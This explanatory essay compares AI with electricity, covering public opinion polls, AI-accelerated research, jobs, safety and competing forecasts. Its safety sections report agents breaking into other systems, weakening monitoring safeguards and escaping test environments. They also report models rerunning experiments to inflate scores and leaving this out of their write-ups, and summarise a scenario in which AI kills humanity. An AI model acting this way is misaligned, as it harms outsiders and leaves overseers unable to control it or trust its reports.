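Most polls find that more Americans expect AI to cause harm than to bring benefits. The table gives results from three pollsters that surveyed American adults: the Pew Research Center (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and AP-NORC, a partnership of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

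| Source | Dates in 2026 and sample | Question | Answers, in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 17–23; 5,119 | What impact will AI have on society over the next 20 years? | Negative 40, positive 16, equally both 31 |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 17–23; 5,119 | How fast is AI advancing? | Too quickly 63, about right 19, too slowly 2 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19; 1,320 | What impact will AI have on the United States over the next 10 years? | Negative 39, positive 18, equal 35 |
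| Labow | September 24–28; 2,140 | How fast is AI developing in the United States? | Too fast 64, about right 27, too slow 8 |

According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Only 9 percent in 2026 thought it did more good than harm.

*One More Reason Americans Hate AI* (Krugman, 2026) reports a September 2026 Wall Street Journal poll in which 28 percent of respondents wanted AI to move ahead at full speed. The rest wanted to slow it down or stop it, temporarily or permanently. Similarly, 35 percent in the AP-NORC poll thought the pace was about right or too slow. A CBS News poll from the same month as the Journal's, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

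A poll's wording and method can greatly change its result. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters in a December Fox News poll preferred careful development to rapid development. "Careful" is an easy word to agree with, although the rapid option mentioned staying ahead of countries like China. An NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters in February and March 2026 found 26 percent favourable to AI and 46 percent negative (The Washington Times, 2026). But a HarrisX poll of 2,011 registered voters in July found 56 percent favourable and 36 percent unfavourable (Barrab, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*).

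More of NBC's voters took neither side, but that explains only part of the gap between the two polls. Among those who took a side, 36 percent viewed AI favourably in NBC's poll and 61 percent in HarrisX's. The HarrisX result is unusual, but it is still a reason not to treat any single percentage as the public's settled view.

Americans are also among the most worried people in the countries that Pew has compared. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025. In both the United States and Italy, 50 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life (Gondola, 2025). Only 10 percent of Americans were mainly excited, compared with 20 percent of Nigerians, 22 percent of South Koreans and Swedes, and 29 percent of Israelis, the highest share in any country surveyed.

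### Do people who use AI trust it more?

People who use AI often are more hopeful about it, but on some subjects they are as worried as everyone else. The Annenberg survey divided Americans by how often they had used AI in the past month. The table shows the percentage in each group who expected a negative effect or, in the last row, opposed new data centres in their area.

| Subject | Never used | Used once to a few times | Used many times or almost daily |
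|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54 | 40 | 29 |
| Education and skills | 49 | 42 | 31 |
| Jobs | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| Privacy and data security | 68 | 69 | 69 |
| New data centres nearby | 64 | 60 | 60 |

Using AI may make people more hopeful about it, or hopeful people may be more likely to use it. Either way, the differences in opinion between users and non-users are too small for more use to change national opinion quickly. About a fifth of adults had not used AI in the past month. If they all adopted the views of occasional users, the proportion of adults expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country would fall by only about 3 percentage points.

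Young adults' views particularly challenge the idea that using a technology builds trust in it. Pew found that Americans under 50 were twice as likely to use ChatGPT as older ones, yet 48 percent of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 and over. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. Familiarity may have a different effect in other countries. In South Korea, the Pew Research Center (2025) found that 39 percent of people who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited about it, compared with 19 percent of those who had heard a little.

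### Trust in the companies and the regulators

As with electricity, many people use AI without trusting the companies behind it. In Pew's 2026 survey, about 60 percent of adults lacked confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup found that 27 percent trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024.

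Americans have even less confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Pew found that 67 percent had little or none, up from 62 percent in 2024. In AP-NORC's poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well. Most Americans still want more regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 68 percent said the government had done too little and 8 percent said too much.

These answers are compatible, because people can want a strong regulator while doubting that they have one. But that doubt would make safety labels like those on early electrical goods reassure fewer people, because a label reassures only those who trust the issuer.

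People in many other countries are more confident in their governments. Across the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey, 55 percent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). In the typical country, 53 percent trusted the European Union to do so, 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China, according to the Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025).

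### Why do so many Americans distrust AI?

Krugman argues that AI has enriched a few people and done little for everyone else. Data centres employ hardly any workers once they are running, and about two-thirds of the money spent on a large one goes on computers and related systems, most of them imported. The AI researcher Lambert (2026) similarly argues in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* that earlier industrial revolutions gave ordinary people cheaper clothes, better lamps and indoor plumbing, whereas AI has so far given most people slightly better internet searches and amusing pictures. Patients who take a new drug may never learn that AI helped to discover it.

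Lambert's history is too favorable to the earlier technologies, whose benefits took decades to reach most British workers and American farms. Personal benefit also isn't enough to create goodwill. In a January 2026 survey of 1,005 voters reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 45 percent of those under 30 said AI had helped them and 28 percent said it had harmed them. Yet young adults are the group most likely to expect it to harm society.

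Fear for jobs is more widespread. Gallup found that 79 percent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025, even though AI's measured effect on the economy is still small. Fewer people fear for their own work. In Annenberg's spring survey, 29 percent of respondents, or about 4 in 10 of those with work, worried about losing their job or some of their hours. Like the resisters Juma describes, people may oppose a loss they expect before it happens. But heavy users of AI are as pessimistic about jobs as non-users and much more hopeful about AI overall, so job fears cannot explain why the two groups view AI differently.

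Data centres bring AI's drawbacks into people's neighbourhoods. Krugman mentions that they use land, electricity and water, and that those generating their own power pollute. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49 to 61 percent between early spring and summer 2026. Over the same months, the share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Most respondents took part in both surveys, so a change in who answered does not explain the result. Opposition to data centres can evidently grow without people becoming more pessimistic about AI itself.

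Some of the fear comes from the industry's own warnings. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to as much as 20 percent within one to five years. Krugman believes companies made such predictions partly to impress investors and frighten businesses into buying AI, but that motive would not make the warnings false. AI agents have since broken into other organisations' computers, so some of the public's fear may be a reasonable response to events.

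Some distrust of AI may also come from distrust that people already felt towards technology companies and government. Lambert thinks data centres would not have become such a prominent political issue if AI had arrived decades after the disputes over Google and Meta. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), says many Americans expect to lose from AI because of their experience of technology over the last 20 years. The fall in goodwill between 2015 and 2022 supports this view, since it came before most people had used a chatbot. But people seem to judge AI by what it will do in each field as well as by who controls it. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57 percent of Americans expected AI to help medical research, while in its summer survey 58 percent expected it to harm employment, and distrust of companies cannot by itself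 explain that difference.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Most of these polls compare different people at one moment, so they cannot show what would change someone's mind. Researchers could give good AI tools and training to a random half of a group of volunteers, then ask everyone the same questions a year later. If a lack of benefits is the main cause of distrust, those who found the tools useful should trust AI more, and perhaps its makers too. If fear for jobs matters more, they might value the tools and still oppose faster development.

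Pollsters could test how data centres affect trust in AI by repeatedly surveying the same residents in towns where a company proposes one and in similar towns without a proposal. They would need to start before the announcement, because companies may choose places where they expect little opposition. Pollsters could also interview the same workers before and after their employers adopt AI to see whether trust falls mainly where people lose jobs or hours.

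An experiment could also separate the effect of a warning's content from the effect of its source. One group would read a prediction of job losses from an AI company, a second would read the same prediction from an independent economist, and a third would read nothing. If both warnings had the same effect on trust in AI firms, people would be responding to the prediction. If only the company's warning reduced trust, the company's motives would matter more. Asking the same people about other new technologies, such as a new vaccine or reactor, would show how much of their distrust is specific to AI.

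## Where does the comparison between AI and electricity break down?

A historical comparison can show that it is too early to be disappointed with a technology, but not that productivity must surge, or when. David and Wright gave this warning in 1999 about their own comparison between electric motors and computers. Motors in American factories multiplied between 1899 and 1914 almost exactly as fast as computers' share of business equipment later grew, but David and Wright thought such matches were probably coincidences. How a technology spreads depends on what firms and governments decide and expect, and most of those decisions about computers had not yet been made.

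The history of office computing shows how much such decisions matter, and nobody could have predicted it from the history of electric motors. In the 1970s offices bought machines that did only word processing, and single-purpose systems for other tasks were beginning to appear. Personal computers were more flexible and could run new software, so by the mid-1980s they were displacing these systems. Office workers produced better-looking reports, but their employers organised the work much as before.

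AI may also differ from electricity in more basic ways. It could speed up invention itself, replace people instead of engines, spread without users needing much new equipment, and act in ways nobody intended.

### Could AI speed up invention?

Crafts argues that the industrial revolution mattered most for the "invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technological progress in the long run even though productivity grew slowly at the time. He thinks AI could be the basis of another industrial revolution because it may make research more productive. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018) had already suggested that AI might matter more as a method of invention than as a way to make the existing economy more efficient.

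Electricity also prompted inventions, but people had to design them. AI can do part of the work of improving AI, so each improvement might bring the next one sooner.

The steps that AI cannot do limit how much it can speed up research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with six spent on programming and four on choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and judging the results. If AI cuts the programming to one week, the project takes five weeks and the laboratory works twice as fast. Even if AI did the programming instantly, the project would still take four weeks, so the laboratory could work at most 2.5 times as fast.

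OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, measures how much of this work the company's AI agents can do. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents had a 79 percent success rate at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers decide which tasks to give the agents and may have become better at choosing, so better agents may explain only part of the rise.

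The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the ideas behind one recent model, but said an agent had helped produce key insights for its successor.

The main outside evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes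 about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project. It gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each of computing time on AI chips to invent a training method as good as a recently published one they had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Adjusted for the extra time it took, Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the published method's gain, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Newer models that had probably seen the published paper during training still could not match the method's results, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well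 as having them. The test covered only one method, and Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than models would have done a year earlier.

The results from METR and Epoch AI are compatible, because AI can save researchers a great deal of time without being able to replace them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of agents use narrow tasks whose results are easy to check, while much research is more open-ended.

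Computers can check many results in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an internal model's new results on long-standing problems, with many of the proofs in a form that a computer can verify. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. In medicine or engineering, checking an idea often takes a clinical trial or a working prototype, which AI cannot speed up as easily.

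Faster invention would not remove the other obstacles that slowed electricity's adoption, such as a lack of money or owners' reluctance to scrap working equipment. AI's effect on research is therefore a better reason to expect large gains eventually than to expect them soon.

### What if AI replaces human labour?

Garfinkel (2023) argues in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics, but gradually and unevenly. He expects a more profound change if AI eventually takes over human labour in most fields. The closest precedents would then be the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when people moved from hunting and gathering to farming.

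An electric motor replaced a steam engine or a waterwheel, but people still had to run the machines it drove, which helped workers share in the gains. In the weavers' town, wages could rise once owners had bought enough looms, because every two looms needed a weaver. If the looms ran themselves, owners could buy another thousand without hiring anyone, and Allen's account of how Engels' pause ended would no longer apply.

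People might still find work even if AI were better than them at everything, because computing capacity is limited. Suppose an hour of computing can produce software worth $100 or translations worth $20, while a person can produce translations worth $10 in an hour. Firms will use computers for the software and pay people up to $10 an hour to translate. But if firms build so many data centres that an hour of computing costs only $5, competition will cut the price of the translations it can produce from $20 to $5. A person, who translates half as fast, can then earn at most $2.50 an hour. So a limit on computing may preserve jobs, but it does not guarantee that they pay enough to live on.

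Current models cannot do most jobs on their own. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models scored 65 percent on average. Someone would still have to find and fix errors and omissions, so this score does not mean an employer could do without 65 percent of its staff.

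Employers may need fewer people long before AI can do a whole job, though. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical and the respondents work for a company that builds agents, so the figure is weak evidence about other workplaces. The comparison with electricity is useful as long as people remain essential to most production, but it is of little use for predicting wages if they no longer are.

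### Does AI need less new equipment?

A manufacturer who switched from steam to electricity often needed new machines and a new building, while a law firm that tries AI can use the computers it already has. Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, argue that AI can spread almost instantly over digital networks, and note that ChatGPT had over 100 million users two months after its launch. They infer that AI could also raise productivity sooner, "if effectively integrated". That integration may account for most of the delay, and they do not measure how long it takes.

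Factories with cheap power gained early, which partly supports the view that access was the main obstacle to benefiting from electricity. Most American firms can already buy AI, so if access were the main obstacle there too, firms that adopted it early should be gaining by now. The evidence on those firms is mixed.

Use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, suggests that organisation matters even when equipment is not an obstacle. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex. Use elsewhere is lower and more uneven, although total active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Other firms can buy the same tool and run it on ordinary computers, so a lack of equipment cannot explain much of the gap. OpenAI's employees work beside the people who built Codex, while other firms have to find out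 for themselves which tasks to give it and how to check the results.

Johnston and colleagues also found that the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as much text with AI in June 2026 as in November 2025. That shows a rapid change in how people work, but it doesn't measure how much more legal work they finished.

AI still needs physical equipment, but suppliers build it instead of users. In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) propose calling AI a "large technical system" instead of a general-purpose technology. Historians use that term for networks such as railways and power grids, whose parts have to develop together. AI similarly depends on chip factories, data centres and power stations. Electricity users also switched from their own generating equipment to a shared supply. In this respect, a firm adopting AI today is more like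 a manufacturer in the 1920s than one in the 1890s, though it probably has even less to build.

### Can engineers make AI safe as they did electricity?

Most electrical accidents harmed people near a wire or inside a building, and engineers understood the cause. They can use a fuse to prevent a fire without having to predict anyone's behaviour.

AI agents can cause harm far from where they run, and that harm can be harder to explain than an electrical fault. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test and that others had weakened safeguards meant to detect bad behaviour. According to EconoTimes, California has sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from test environments. One model may also run in thousands of firms, so the same flaw could appear in all of them at once.

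The models in Epoch AI's test showed a milder form of unintended behaviour. When they struggled to make progress, both reran nearly identical experiments, which made a good score by chance more likely. Their recorded reasoning included statements that this would inflate the results, but one write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and the other left them out. Owen and Bye could not tell how far this was due to deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. It is difficult to design a safeguard like an electrical fuse for a fault with so many possible causes.

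Electricity did not look controllable in 1889 either, but wiring codes, product tests and buried cables later made it much safer. AI companies are taking comparable steps. OpenAI has tightened its monitoring and restricted internet access during development, and its researchers' recorded contributions to safety work rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026.

These steps may be enough, but electrical engineers had an advantage that AI developers lack. The properties of electric current stayed the same while engineers learned to control it. AI companies release more capable models every few months, so a safeguard that works on one model may fail on the next.

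### AI as normal technology, or AI 2027?

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI to transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they repeat their argument that many steps separate a more capable model from an effect on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. In their view, firms, governments and individuals therefore have many chances to influence the outcome. They accept that a "normal" technology can still be harmful or unpredictable, and they want institutions that can respond quickly to harms nobody foresaw.

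*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the same year, describes a much faster change. A fictional company uses AI agents to speed up its research, the agents help to build better agents, and by the end of 2027 AI far surpasses people at almost all mental work. In one of the two endings AI kills humanity, and in the other the company slows down in time to keep control.

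| Question | AI as Normal Technology | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if AI improves itself? | It still has to pass through slow changes in firms and institutions | Its abilities grow so fast that institutions cannot keep up |
| Where do the main dangers arise? | Where people deploy AI | Inside the company that develops it, often before the public can use the newest model |
| What limits AI's power? | Largely things outside the AI system, which a better design cannot overcome | Largely its own abilities, which let it get around outside limits |

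METR's findings at Anthropic support *AI 2027* on how fast AI can improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts them several months ahead of the scenario's timeline, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or research could hit a bottleneck. Epoch AI's test is evidence against that pace. Neither result settles the wider dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself.

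The incidents of 2026 challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's claim more directly, since agents harmed outsiders during testing, before any customer had deployed them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that connecting an agent to the internet is a form of deployment. Their claim would then hold, but it would be less reassuring, because a company can connect an agent in an afternoon, before any customer, court or regulator can object.

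Kokotajlo's record supports part of each view. In 2021 he wrote a forecast of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he has conceded. His record is a reason to take his technical forecasts seriously, but it also suggests that technical progress is a poor guide to what society will do with it.

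The history of electricity helps Narayanan and Kapoor explain why whole economies change slowly. It has little bearing on whether a single company could develop something dangerous before the economy changes, because AI might be able to improve itself, which no dynamo could do.

### Does a slow payoff leave time to adapt?

A technology can do harm long before it raises productivity. John Feeks was electrocuted on wires in New York in 1889, thirty years before electricity greatly boosted manufacturing. In 2026, AI agents were breaking into computer systems even though AI had added little to measured national productivity. A government therefore cannot use productivity statistics to judge how long it has to prepare for accidents.

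Extra time also helps only if people use it. New York's lighting companies and Britain's railways put off safety measures for years, until fatal accidents led the authorities to impose them.

The idea that a slow payoff leaves time to adapt works better for jobs, because employers usually have to adopt a technology before it displaces many workers. If people work for about 40 years, roughly 2.5 percent of an occupation retires each year, so it can shrink at that rate without anyone losing a job. The number of British handloom weavers fell by about 5.6 percent a year between 1820 and 1850, too fast for retirement to absorb even though the decline took thirty years. Slow adoption of AI would protect today's workers only if their occupations shrank no faster than people retired, or if displaced workers could move to other good jobs.

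AI's abilities can create dangers before AI is widely adopted. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Some people in the industry want to create more time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

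### Do long-run gains justify early harm?

Delay can also cause deaths, which is the best argument for accepting some early harm. Rural infants died during the decades their parents waited for electric pumps and refrigerators. If governments had responded to the accidents of 1889 by banning high-voltage power, many families would have waited even longer.

Governments could make electricity safer without giving it up, for example by requiring buried wires or taller chimneys on power stations. The benefits of electricity can justify only the harms that people could not have prevented at a reasonable cost.

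The people harmed were often not the ones who gained. Suppose a machine saves a town's cloth buyers £100 a year but lowers a weaver's income by £40. The buyers could pay him £40 and still be £60 better off, which is why an economist might call the machine an improvement. But if they pay him nothing, he is £40 poorer. A large gain for everyone else is therefore a reason to compensate him, because they can afford to.

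The industrial revolution is also a weak precedent for asking a whole generation of workers to accept lower living standards. If Crafts is right, technology did not lower living standards for British workers in general, so their history is not evidence that such a sacrifice is worth making.

We also know that electricity brought gains, whereas AI's gains are still uncertain and some of its possible harms are much larger. Engineers made electricity safer by learning from accidents that killed some people but left society able to correct its mistakes. If an AI accident were as bad as the worse ending of *AI 2027*, nobody would be left to learn from it or enjoy the later gains.
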